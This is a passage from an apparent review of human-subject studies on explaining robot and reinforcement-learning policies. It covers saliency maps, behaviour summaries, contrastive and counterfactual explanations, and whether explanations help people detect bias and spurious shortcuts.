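Towers and colleagues included the goal of losing a life, which no sensible human player would pursue, to find out whether people recognise behaviour that looks irrational to them. Recognising such behaviour matters when someone is debugging a robot.

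The 100 participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the program's decision, and chose one of the four goals. They answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Accuracy | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Average rating of own understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the program's play from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
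| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

People did better with the two explanations that looked beyond the next action than with the two that covered only that action, but they beat chance for all four goals only with the videos. Accuracy with the videos ranged from 69% for eating pills and ghosts to 41% for eating dots. When the program's goal was to eat dots, people chose pills and ghosts about as often as the correct answer, probably because programs with either goal spend much of their time eating things in the maze.

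Expected rewards mainly helped participants identify one goal, losing a life. Accuracy was 50.5% for that goal and close to chance for the other three. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus sign alone. To tell the other goals apart, they had to work out which one would produce rewards of a given size and frequency.

When the explanation described the program's next action in words, people correctly identified survival as the goal 46.5% of the time. But they chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers (36%) across all goals, and guessing survival at that rate without looking at the explanation would be right about 36% of the time when survival was the goal. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the program was playing sensibly. People who answered correctly with this explanation also tended to take longer,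 perhaps because they were imagining how the action could serve each goal.

The saliency maps consistently misled people, and the most common answer for every goal was wrong. When the program was trying to lose a life, for example, 37 of 100 answers were that it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues point out that a saliency map can reveal a goal only if the features people think matter for that goal are the ones that matter in the network. A highlighted ghost might be something to avoid, chase or run into, and the map looks much the same in each case.

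People were often confident in these wrong answers. With saliency maps, they felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those 188 were correct. When the explanation gave the next action in words, 21% of the "very confident" answers were correct, compared with 29% of the "unconfident" ones. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy only for the videos, where accuracy rose from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones, excluding five answers that people gave with almost no confidence.

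The ratings in the table were also a poor guide to accuracy. Participants felt they understood the descriptions of the next action in words almost as well as the videos, but their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower. They gave the lowest rating to the expected rewards, which came second in accuracy. A developer who chose between these explanations by asking users which was clearer could easily pick one that didn't help them answer correctly.

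The study had no group that watched ordinary clips of the program playing, so the videos may have helped simply because they showed more behaviour. An operator who has already seen weeks of a robot's behaviour might gain less from them. None of the four explanations compared the chosen action with a named alternative, so the results are also weak evidence about contrastive explanations. Towers and colleagues add that some participants found the explanations or the task confusing, and that the programs were sometimes bad at achieving their own goals.

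### Summaries of behaviour with explanations of single decisions

The success of the videos raises the question of which behaviour to show, because nobody can watch everything a robot does. A behaviour summary is a small set of clips or pictures of a policy in selected situations. The HIGHLIGHTS method selects moments in which the choice of action makes a large difference:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

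The two terms are the values of the best and worst actions in situation s. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of difference to find the critical squares on a robot's route. The summary would probably include a clip of the corridor robot behind the nurse, but not one of it in an empty corridor, where a small change of speed hardly matters.

A summary shows what a policy does but not why, so researchers have added explanations of individual decisions. Huber and colleagues tried saliency maps in 2021 and found that they added little. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues replaced the maps with reward bars like those in the tank game that Anderson and colleagues studied. They also compared HIGHLIGHTS with a random selection of moments, which gave four groups.

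One experiment used a simulated car on a motorway (127 people) and the other used Pacman (159 people). Participants saw pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and said which one the program prioritised or whether it was indifferent. Reward bars significantly improved their accuracy in both experiments. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only without the bars. Overall, people with bars did about equally well however the moments were selected.

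Combining HIGHLIGHTS with bars may have helped people judge priorities that were close in value. One car earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, so its priorities were hard to tell apart. Accuracy for this car was 55% with HIGHLIGHTS and bars, 44% with random moments and bars, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with random moments alone. But the margins of error for the two groups with bars overlap widely, so the extra benefit of HIGHLIGHTS is uncertain.

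Septon and colleagues suggest that reward bars may have suited the task too well. The question was which reward mattered more to the program, and the bars charted almost exactly that. Participants could read off the tallest bar without learning how the car would behave in traffic. The groups with bars also saw still pictures while the others saw videos, so the bars were not the only difference between the groups.

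*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) showed people the foil on video. Its method, COViz, makes the simulated car take its second-best action once and then follow its policy for a few more steps. In the video, a red rectangle separates from the real car and follows this alternative path. For the corridor robot, an operator could watch a copy of the robot steer round the nurse and get stuck beside the trolley.

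Many alternatives are uninformative because the policy quickly undoes the forced action and returns to its original path. Amitai and colleagues therefore chose moments according to how different the two final situations were:

importance = | V(end of the fact) − V(end of the foil) |

V is the policy's estimate of the remaining reward. Using V favours choices with lasting consequences, but it relies on the estimate being right.

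Participants again judged which of two rewards a car gave more weight. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people each saw the three kinds other than the plain summary.

| Explanation | Share correct, first study | Share correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.31 | not tested |
| Videos of the foil | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
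| Videos of the foil and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination of video and bars did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Amitai and colleagues argue that the two complement each other, because the video shows what would have happened and the bars show how the policy valued it. In the tank game, by contrast, people with both saliency maps and reward bars did worst at some decisions. Adding a second explanation seems to help when it covers something the first does not.

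It is unclear how good these scores are in absolute terms. Amitai and colleagues describe both single explanations as better than random guessing, but their example question offers only two rewards, and guessing between two would average 0.5. In the second study, people always saw the combination last, after practising with the other explanations, so practice may have raised their scores. The gain was nearly the same in the first study, which doesn't have this problem.

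In the second study, the combination helped participants most, but 26 of the 49 ranked it last, and one called it too confusing. Twenty-eight ranked the videos of the foil first. In the first study, the group with only the summary had the lowest accuracy and the highest average satisfaction rating, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) changed the situation instead of the action, generating altered game pictures that would make a Pacman program choose a different move. They then asked participants to select up to two objects that mattered most to the program's strategy. Towers and colleagues list this among several studies in which people did poorly but felt confident.

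### Describing a policy by its differences from a known one

An operator often knows a similar policy, such as the one the robot had before a software update. A developer could then describe only what has changed, for instance that the robot drives as before but now stops at open doors. This is a contrastive explanation that compares whole policies instead of single actions. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether such descriptions are easier to use than complete ones.

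The experiment used a maze of 20 by 20 squares. Participants first memorised the policy of a player called Alice, who goes up if her vertical position is below 10, goes down otherwise, and stays put if something blocks her. They then received a decision tree for another player's policy and predicted that player's move from a marked square, with the tree still in view. Every branch of a complete tree ended in a move, while a contrastive tree gave moves only where the player differed from Alice and otherwise referred back to her policy.

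The researchers varied the size of both trees, with four or five end points in a small tree and nine or ten in a large one. They excluded 36 of the 87 people they recruited for failing the practice questions twice, so the results describe people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees.

| Size of the trees | Faster | Felt easier | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
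|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | No significant difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
| Complete small, contrastive large | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Complete large, contrastive small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |
| Both large | Complete | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |

The contrastive tree was never significantly better, even when it was about half the size. Accuracy was higher with the contrastive tree in that case, but none of the differences in accuracy were significant. Forgetting Alice's policy probably doesn't explain this, since 98% of participants recalled it correctly halfway through. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the effort of keeping a second policy in mind offsets the effort saved by reading a shorter tree.

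They expect contrastive descriptions to do better when a complete description is too large to understand. The experiment could not test this because every tree had to fit on a screen, and a real robot's policy would usually need far more than ten end points. The participants had also only just met Alice. An operator who has worked with the old version of a robot for months may remember its behaviour more easily, and would probably gain more from a list of changes.

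All participants could see the tree while predicting, so the experiment measured how well they could apply a description, not how well they remembered it. The policies were also random rules with no goal, so participants could not infer missing details from a purpose, as an operator might with a robot that is obviously delivering linen.

### Judging whether a plan fits the operator's priorities

Operators often need to know whether a robot's priorities match their own. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) develops contrastive explanations for this purpose. It uses a mobile robot that has to cross a building quickly without hitting obstacles or intruding on private areas. The robot's planner minimizes a weighted sum of travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness.

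For each objective in turn, the program looks for the best plan that would do better on that objective than the chosen plan does. Let Cⱼ be the cost of objective j, kⱼ its weight, and i the objective to improve. The program searches for the plan that minimises

Σ kⱼCⱼ (over all j except i) + k′ᵢCᵢ

while keeping objective i below a set limit. The weight k′ᵢ is small because the limit already takes care of that objective. The alternatives are also Pareto-optimal, which means that no other plan improves on them in one respect without being worse in another.

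The hospital planner from the earlier example illustrates the search. The planner chose route A, which costs 30 for length, 2 for risk and 3 for turning. Route B costs 20, 18 and 2 for the same three factors, and route C costs 28, 2 and 12.

If the program looks for a route at least 2 points shorter than A, both B and C qualify. The program picks C because it has the lower total on the other two objectives, 14 against B's 20. The explanation would be that the robot could have taken a route 2 points shorter, but that this was not worth 9 more points of turning. If the route must be at least 5 points shorter, only B qualifies, and the explanation is about risk. The developer's choice of limit affects which trade-off the operator learns about. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that a limit too close to the chosen plan's value can produce an alternative that barely differs from that plan.

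B is the only route that improves on A for turning. No route improves on A for risk, and the program reports this. The program gives the gains and losses in familiar units, such as minutes and expected collisions. Intrusiveness has no such unit, so the program counts the places where the robot would be "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive".

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on 99 online participants. Each received a set of priorities in dollars, such as $1 for every second of travel, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best one available for those priorities. It was in half the scenarios, and in the rest the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the plan on a map with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 also saw the explanation with one to three alternatives.

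The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The regression coefficients imply the following chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

| Scenario | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot shared the participant's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| The robot had different priorities | 44% | 75% |

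Sukkerd and colleagues write that people with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be right, but they confuse odds with probability. The probability of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.3 in one kind of scenario and 1.7 in the other. These gains are still large, and bigger than those in most of the prediction tests.

Without an explanation, people did worse than chance when the robot's priorities differed from theirs. They were no less confident in these scenarios, so they had little sense that anything was wrong. Explanations made people more accurate and raised their confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. By contrast, people who looked at saliency maps of Ms. Pacman were confident without being more accurate.

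The participants may have succeeded without understanding how the robot weighed its objectives. They had their priorities in dollars and could use a calculator, so they could work out the cost of each alternative and compare it with that of the robot's plan. The control group had no alternatives to compare. In the hospital, an operator who gave risk half as much weight as the planner does could use the same method to find that B is cheaper than A. That is enough to reject the robot's plan, which may be all the operator needs. But real operators seldom know what a minute or a near miss is worth to them, and the study did not test people with only a rough idea of their priorities.

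### Choosing what to compare

This method improves each objective in turn, so it gives people several contrasts. An operator who asks one contrastive question gets only one contrast, and may stop looking for other patterns. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020), in *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, found such an effect in an experiment with 340 adults. Someone explaining why Alex rather than somebody else ate the cake looks for differences between people, while someone explaining why Alex ate the cake rather than another food looks for differences between foods.

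In the experiment, people had to find several kinds of pattern to predict the outcome as accurately as possible. Those who committed to one contrast were worse at finding patterns outside it. The patterns had nothing to do with robots, but a robot operator could make the same mistake. An operator who always asks why the robot slowed down instead of steering round people would learn a lot about gaps and trolleys, but might never notice that it also drives more slowly on polished floors.

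One remedy is to let operators search for behaviour themselves. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a system that finds clips of a policy that match a user's query. The user chooses from menus how the clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between, such as a car starting in lane 1 behind another car and finishing in lane 4. The program translates the query into a formula about the order of events and searches a library of recorded clips for matches. The menus for the motorway allow 30,000 queries.

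Amitai and colleagues found that people without training in logic could write and understand these queries. In a second study, people with some knowledge of AI used the system to debug a program, and did better than people who had a fixed summary of its behaviour. Those using the system formed hypotheses about the program and searched for clips that could refute them. The clips show only what the policy did in the recorded runs, so a user can't ask about a situation that never came up.

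But control alone may not explain such gains, because people who choose their own queries often see more relevant information. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of control from that of relevance. They gave 64 students half an hour to work out how a program classified ten cases described by unnamed numbers. The students could all generate as many counterfactual examples as they liked, each showing small changes to a case that would reverse its classification.

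For one group, the program fixed how readily each number could change, and for another it varied this at random. The last group controlled these settings with sliders and could exclude a number. Afterwards, the students named the numbers that mattered and predicted how new cases would be classified.

| Measure | Fixed settings | Random settings | Own control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
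| Own rating of understanding (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Cases selected and sets of examples generated | 63 | 99 | 124 |

Students with their own control explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings but understood no more. They also found the task more frustrating and demanding, and felt they understood the program less. Kölmel and colleagues note that the task was simple, and scores above 7 left limited room for improvement. A robot's policy is harder to work out, so control might matter more there, but it might also give people more ways to get confused. Kölmel and colleagues recommend guiding users towards informative comparisons instead of just adding controls.

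### Explanations that state a purpose

People tend to describe behaviour in terms of goals even when they aren't asked to. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short animations of cars in traffic and asked them to write about one car in four ways. When asked only to describe what the car did, people still used phrases such as "to let" or "in order to" in 38% of their answers.

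The other three requests were for explanations of why the car took its actions rather than others to reach its goal, what influenced the car, and what changes to the scene would make it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the 986 explanations. The explanations about changes to the scene got slightly but significantly lower quality ratings than the other two kinds, even though they were longer on average and raters generally preferred longer explanations.

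People preferred explanations that mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions, regardless of the request. Of the features the researchers measured, such mentions best predicted both perceived quality and trust. It made no difference whether the writers believed a person or a computer was driving.

Gyevnar and colleagues' request about purpose was also contrastive, because they asked why the car chose its actions over others, though they present the result as a preference for purpose over counterfactuals. The less popular answers were about a different situation. They point out that a statement about a different action can convey a purpose. "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped" gives a cause, while "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" also conveys what stopping was for. The equivalent in the corridor would be "If the robot had tried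 to steer round the nurse, it would have got stuck beside the trolley."

The raters judged how good the explanations seemed, but nobody tested whether they could identify the car's goal. They also hadn't learned from the animations where the car was going, so an explanation that mentioned its destination gave them information that an operator who sent the robot to the ward would already have.

A stated purpose can also be wrong, and people may accept it too readily. The participants who read a description of Ms. Pacman's next action tended to think the goal was survival, even when the program was trying to lose a life. An operator who reads that a robot slowed down to protect the nurse would probably find this plausible. If the policy had only learned that driving slowly near obstacles avoids a penalty, the operator might wrongly expect the robot to slow down for a person it could easily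 pass at full speed.

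## Whether explanations reveal bias and reliance on the wrong features

A robot is biased if it treats groups of people differently without good reason, for example by leaving children less room than adults. An operator may know that a robot slows down for people but not that it slows down later for some than for others.

A robot can also rely on a spurious feature, one that just happened to coincide with success in training. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training demonstrations, each movement mostly occurred with one background colour. When the background was white, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and that book fell. It succeeded in 44% of attempts.

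*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives a formal definition. Let u be what should decide the action, such as an object's shape and position, and let v be the spurious feature. A sound policy satisfies

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

This means that once u is known, changing v does not change the probability of any action a. The same equation can describe bias if v is the group a person belongs to. A policy may still learn to rely on v if v is easier to learn than u, even if u better predicts the right action. Ordinary tests often miss this fault because test data often contain the same coincidences as the training data (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

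### A robot that gives way later to short pedestrians

Robots and cars can treat people differently because of their height. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets and found that they missed children more often than adults, with an average difference in miss rate of 20.14%. The difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

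Suppose a delivery robot estimates the height h and the distance d of any person ahead. It should start braking at the same distance for everyone, but it has learned to brake when

h / d ≥ 0.4

It therefore starts braking 4.5 metres from a 1.8-metre-tall adult but only 3 metres from a 1.2-metre-tall child.

A child is now 4 metres away, and the robot is still driving at 1.0 m/s. It would already have slowed to 0.4 m/s for an adult at that distance. A feature attribution with the adult's height as the baseline gives height a score of +0.6 m/s, so the operator learns that the robot is driving faster because the child is short. A display that drops the sign, as the one in Bonn does, would show only that height mattered. If the baseline were an empty path, the scores would add up to zero because the robot drives at 1.0 m/s in both cases, and the operator might not notice anything wrong.

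A paired contrast runs the same scene twice and changes only the person's height. The operator sees that the robot brakes 1.5 metres earlier for the taller person. The comparison shows the direction and size of the difference, in a unit that matters for safety.

Neither explanation shows that the robot generally gives way later to short people. The difference might occur only in poor light, or only when the person is standing still. Establishing a pattern requires repeating the comparison with many scenes and heights and counting how often the shorter person gets less room.

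The robot's logs are weaker evidence, because children also differ from adults in other ways, such as running more often. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) addresses a similar problem in pedestrian detection by checking whether differences between groups remain among pedestrians who appear at similar sizes in the image. Even if size explains the whole difference, children are still at greater risk.

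### Biased advice on loans

Most experiments on whether people notice these faults are about loans, hiring, parole or image classification, not robots. Some of the difficulties are the same, since a loan officer and a robot operator both have to recognise that a feature in an explanation stands for a group of people, and that one decision is part of a pattern. But the effects may differ in size, because a loan officer can take time to study a table of named features, while an operator watches a moving machine whose inputs may be thousands of pixels.

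*Explainable Agents for Less Bias in Human-Agent Decision Making* (Malhi, Knapic and Främling, 2020) tested a program that recommended whether to approve loans. It was trained on 10,000 invented applications in which women were often rejected because of their gender. Each of the 65 participants decided on 15 applications after seeing the program's recommendations, four of which were biased. Participants didn't learn about the bias until the end. One group saw no explanation. The others saw attribution scores from SHAP or from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the program's behaviour around one case.

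The researchers counted how often people overrode the recommendations:

| Explanation | People | Biased recommendations overridden | Other recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 81 of 220 (37%) |
| LIME | 25 | 63 of 100 (63%) | 87 of 275 (32%) |
| SHAP | 20 | 57 of 80 (71%) | 61 of 220 (28%) |

The figures lean in favour of explanations, especially SHAP, but none of the differences between groups was significant. People with SHAP overrode fewer unbiased recommendations, and this difference had the smallest two-tailed p-value, 0.13. In their slides, Malhi and colleagues describe two results as significant, including the higher number of biased recommendations overridden with LIME (p = 0.71), but they correctly state in the paper that no difference was significant.

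Participants could also override a biased recommendation without noticing the bias. They may have approved a woman's loan just because her income was high. That would explain why people without explanations overrode 60% of the biased recommendations.

### Bias through a proxy

A program can be biased without using a protected feature such as gender or age if it uses a proxy, which is another feature that tends to go with the protected one. In the pedestrian example, a robot might have no estimate of height and rely on how large a person appears in the camera image. The attribution would then highlight apparent size, which looks sensible because people appear larger as they get closer. The 1.2-metre child at 3 metres and the 1.8-metre adult at 4.5 metres appear equally large, so the scores at the moment of braking could be identical.

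*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of bias with 350 participants, who predicted whether people would repay small loans on time. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, which the program relied on directly. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the program was biased against applicants from women's colleges. About 60% of participants also saw a feature attribution, a bar chart showing how far each feature had pushed the prediction towards "on time" or "late".

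Each participant judged ten applicants, five women and five men. The researchers measured the fairness of these judgements as

parity = share of women accepted / share of men accepted

The program accepted two of the five women and three of the five men, which gives a parity of 0.67, where equal treatment would give 1.

When the bias was direct, people who saw attributions were significantly more likely to recognise that the program was unfair. When the bias worked through universities, attributions did not significantly change how fair people thought the program was. In both cases, people who saw attributions made less fair decisions than people who didn't, because they accepted fewer women.

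One reason, judging by participants' comments, may be that the attributions gave them a justification for the biased prediction. Those who saw attributions sometimes adopted the program's view of a school, for example by writing that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good university. An operator might likewise read that a child appeared small in the image and conclude that the robot was right to wait before braking.

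The researchers then warned participants that the program accepted women at only about 65% of the rate for men, and asked them to judge ten more applicants. Some of those in the university condition also saw a chart of which universities were associated with women. Participants who had attributions and both warnings recognised the proxy bias more often and made fairer decisions than before. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than the initial decisions of people who had seen neither attributions nor warnings. The warnings seem mostly to have undone the harm from the attributions.

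Every group received some warning between the two rounds, so practice may also have contributed to the change. Some participants trusted the program despite the warning. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

### Counterfactual explanations in hiring

*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) tested counterfactual explanations. Participants chose between two job candidates, each shown with a photograph and scores for experience, references, soft skills and education. They made 20 choices alone, then 20 with an AI assistant, then another 20 alone. The analysis covered 294 people in four groups. The assistant favoured male candidates in two groups and female candidates in the other two, and one group in each pair also saw explanations.

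Whenever a man and a woman competed, the assistant recommended the candidate of the favoured gender. The explanation then named a qualification on which the other candidate had scored lower, such as education, and falsely indicated that a higher score would have changed the recommendation, when gender alone had decided it. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a plausible explanation hides the bias, but not whether a faithful one, such as "if candidate B had been a man", would have exposed it.

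Only eight of the 294 participants mentioned any systematic bias in answer to an optional question about whether they had noticed anything about the assistant. Others might have suspected bias if the researchers had asked directly. Participants followed the recommendations about 70% of the time, and explanations did not significantly change this rate.

The assistant still affected the choices people later made alone. Those who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had seen explanations shifted away from it. The interaction was significant (p = 0.003), but the analysis used only the 130 participants who had judged equally qualified candidates both before and after working with the assistant. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have made people react against the assistant, perhaps unconsciously. They did not test this, and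 the shift away from the assistant's bias was also a shift towards favouring the other gender.

### Stating the bias or showing group scores

A system can report bias directly instead of leaving people to infer it from single decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to decide whether to grant prisoners parole. Each person made decisions without AI help, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The chart showed the overall bias and each feature's contribution to it.

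For each person, the researchers calculated the absolute difference between two groups' parole denial rates. The last column of the table gives this report's calculation of the average difference for someone who decided every case by tossing a coin.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by ethnicity (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap from tossing a coin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
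| With AI recommendation | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people's decisions significantly fairer than the ones they made alone. However, the number of decisions doubled from each condition to the next, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. With eight decisions, each ethnic group has only four prisoners, so one different decision changes the gap by 25 points. The gaps by ethnicity are almost exactly what coin tossing would produce. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions, but judging by the table, those unequal numbers could explain much of the improvement.

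The study also could not test whether the charts exposed a biased program, because there was no real bias to find. The researchers generated the charts with random numbers and balanced the recommendations across groups. Participants identified the amount of bias shown in a chart 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They rated the version with charts least usable.

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested scores for whole groups on a program with built-in biases. A dashboard covered 10,000 invented job seekers and compared, for example, how often the program suggested vacancies to people of different ages. Most of the 70 participants, who were human resources staff and job seekers, identified the most disadvantaged group. Their median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was only 43%, so people could find the bias without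 fully understanding the measures.

The scores showed participants which group was disadvantaged, whereas with a single explanation they would have had to work it out. A robot's developer could similarly list the average braking distance for people of different heights. Someone would first have to think of grouping people by height, but an operator could then see the pattern and use a paired contrast to check whether height was the cause.

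### Spurious features that users do not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a faulty feature that nobody has thought of. They trained image classifiers on pictures in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background always appeared with one class. They considered a model faulty if adding that feature to other pictures switched more than 85% of its answers to that class.

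If a picture contained the tag, attribution maps of a faulty model usually highlighted it, but maps of models that ignored the tag tended to highlight it too. For X-rays of hands, the researchers scored each map on its similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. Maps of faulty models scored 0.65 to 0.81, and maps of sound models still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could reject a sound model. For blurred backgrounds, the maps did not reliably reveal the fault.

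In a separate experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds. The researchers told half the groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds. The first, SmoothGrad, is a feature attribution that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. The second, TCAV, measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes. The third listed the training images that most influenced the model's answer. The table gives the median ratings.

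| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV was the only explanation that led people to reject the faulty model, and only when they had been given a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when users do not already suspect the feature. The explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is neutral, and people who saw training images gave the sound model the same rating.

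TCAV's success depends on the user choosing the right concept to test. An operator who suspects that a robot relies on white backgrounds could check this with TCAV, but could also just change the background and watch what the robot does.

Attribution maps may draw attention away from some spurious features. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw maps more often mentioned parts of the pictured animals, such as legs and tails, as reasons for a classifier's answers, while those without maps more often mentioned the background and colour. A map can outline a leg, but it cannot easily show that the overall colour of a scene mattered.

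Later work leaves the question partly open. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how well explanations distinguish faulty models from sound ones, and argues that some methods may reveal unknown spurious features. It uses no human participants, so people may be unable to find this information even if an explanation contains it. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of saliency-map experiments, describes cases in which the maps helped people learn how a classifier worked, but also reports that they did not always enable people to tell whether a classifier was using an image's content or its caption.

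### Finding shortcuts in robot policies

Researchers mostly test whether a robot relies on spurious features by changing the scene or the training data and measuring what the robot does. They often call such reliance a shortcut.

*PerturBot* (2026) describes several shortcuts in robots that handle objects. A robot may reach for an object near its wrist camera instead of the one in the instruction. A robot trained only to pick up the bowl and push everything else may pick up the bowl when told to push it. The word "bowl" was enough to determine the movement in its demonstrations, so the robot didn't need to learn from the verb. More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because the word would still determine the movement. One remedy is to add a decoy object away from the robot's path. The correct movement stays the same, so nobody has to record a new one, but the robot can no longer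 succeed by reaching for the most prominent object.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that vision-language-action models built on different vision-language models differ greatly in how easily they learn shortcuts. Visual shortcuts, such as a link between a camera angle and a task, entered the models' processing in early layers. Some models corrected for them more than others by using the instruction in later layers. An attribution for an early layer could therefore highlight a shortcut that has little effect on the robot's final movement.

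Kim, Kim and colleagues tested for shortcuts with counterfactual views of a task (*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, 2026). They trained policies to predict aspects of the future that stay the same when the scene's appearance changes, which reduced reliance on shortcuts. It also raised average success on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with visual changes, to 69.1%, 11.4 percentage points above the best alternative.

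For the robot that pulled books the wrong way, a method called Cupid traced the failures to demonstrations in which the robot pulled horizontally in front of a white background. After the researchers rebalanced the training data, success rose from 44% to 84%. In the dog-breed experiment, people who saw influential training images did not reject the faulty model. Tracing behaviour to training data may be more useful when a program uses the result to correct the data.

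Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, examine the internal activity of the policy network instead. Their method, MIND, splits this activity into separate features and links them to the robot's position, movement and surroundings. It learns how the features behave before a failure, then uses them to detect failures while the robot is running and to explain what went wrong. To test what a feature does, the researchers change its activity and observe the effect on the robot's actions.

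### A robot arm that names what it is unsure about

A robot can sometimes ask for help before a gap in its training causes a fault. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns from demonstrations how to carry a mug across a table. Demonstrators may concentrate on keeping the mug upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell from this whether they don't care about the laptop or weren't paying attention to it.

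The method calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations:

σᵢ² = Σⱼ ( φᵢ(τⱼ) − φ̄ᵢ )² / (n − 1)

Here φᵢ(τⱼ) is the value of feature i in demonstration j, φ̄ᵢ is its average, and n is the number of demonstrations. The program compares the result with simulations in which the demonstrator did or did not pay attention to that feature. If the variation suggests that the demonstrator was not paying attention to a feature, such as the distance to the laptop, the robot says it is unsure how to handle that feature and asks for more demonstrations.

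Merker and colleagues tested the requests on 12 people, who guided a real Franka arm by hand. All participants knew the four goals, which were to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and people. They gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under each of three conditions. In the first condition, the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance. In the second, it first showed the movement it had learned, and in the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers chose this feature, so the explanation was always correct.

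They then combined the new demonstrations with a fixed initial set and measured how well the robot's learned reward matched the true goals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but worsened by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its movement. The advantage of naming the feature was significant.

However, the program gave extra weight to what the new demonstrations showed about a feature only when the robot had named that feature. Without this weighting, the match worsened by 0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The benefit therefore came largely from how the program used the demonstrations, although the weighting is easier to justify if people know which feature to concentrate on.

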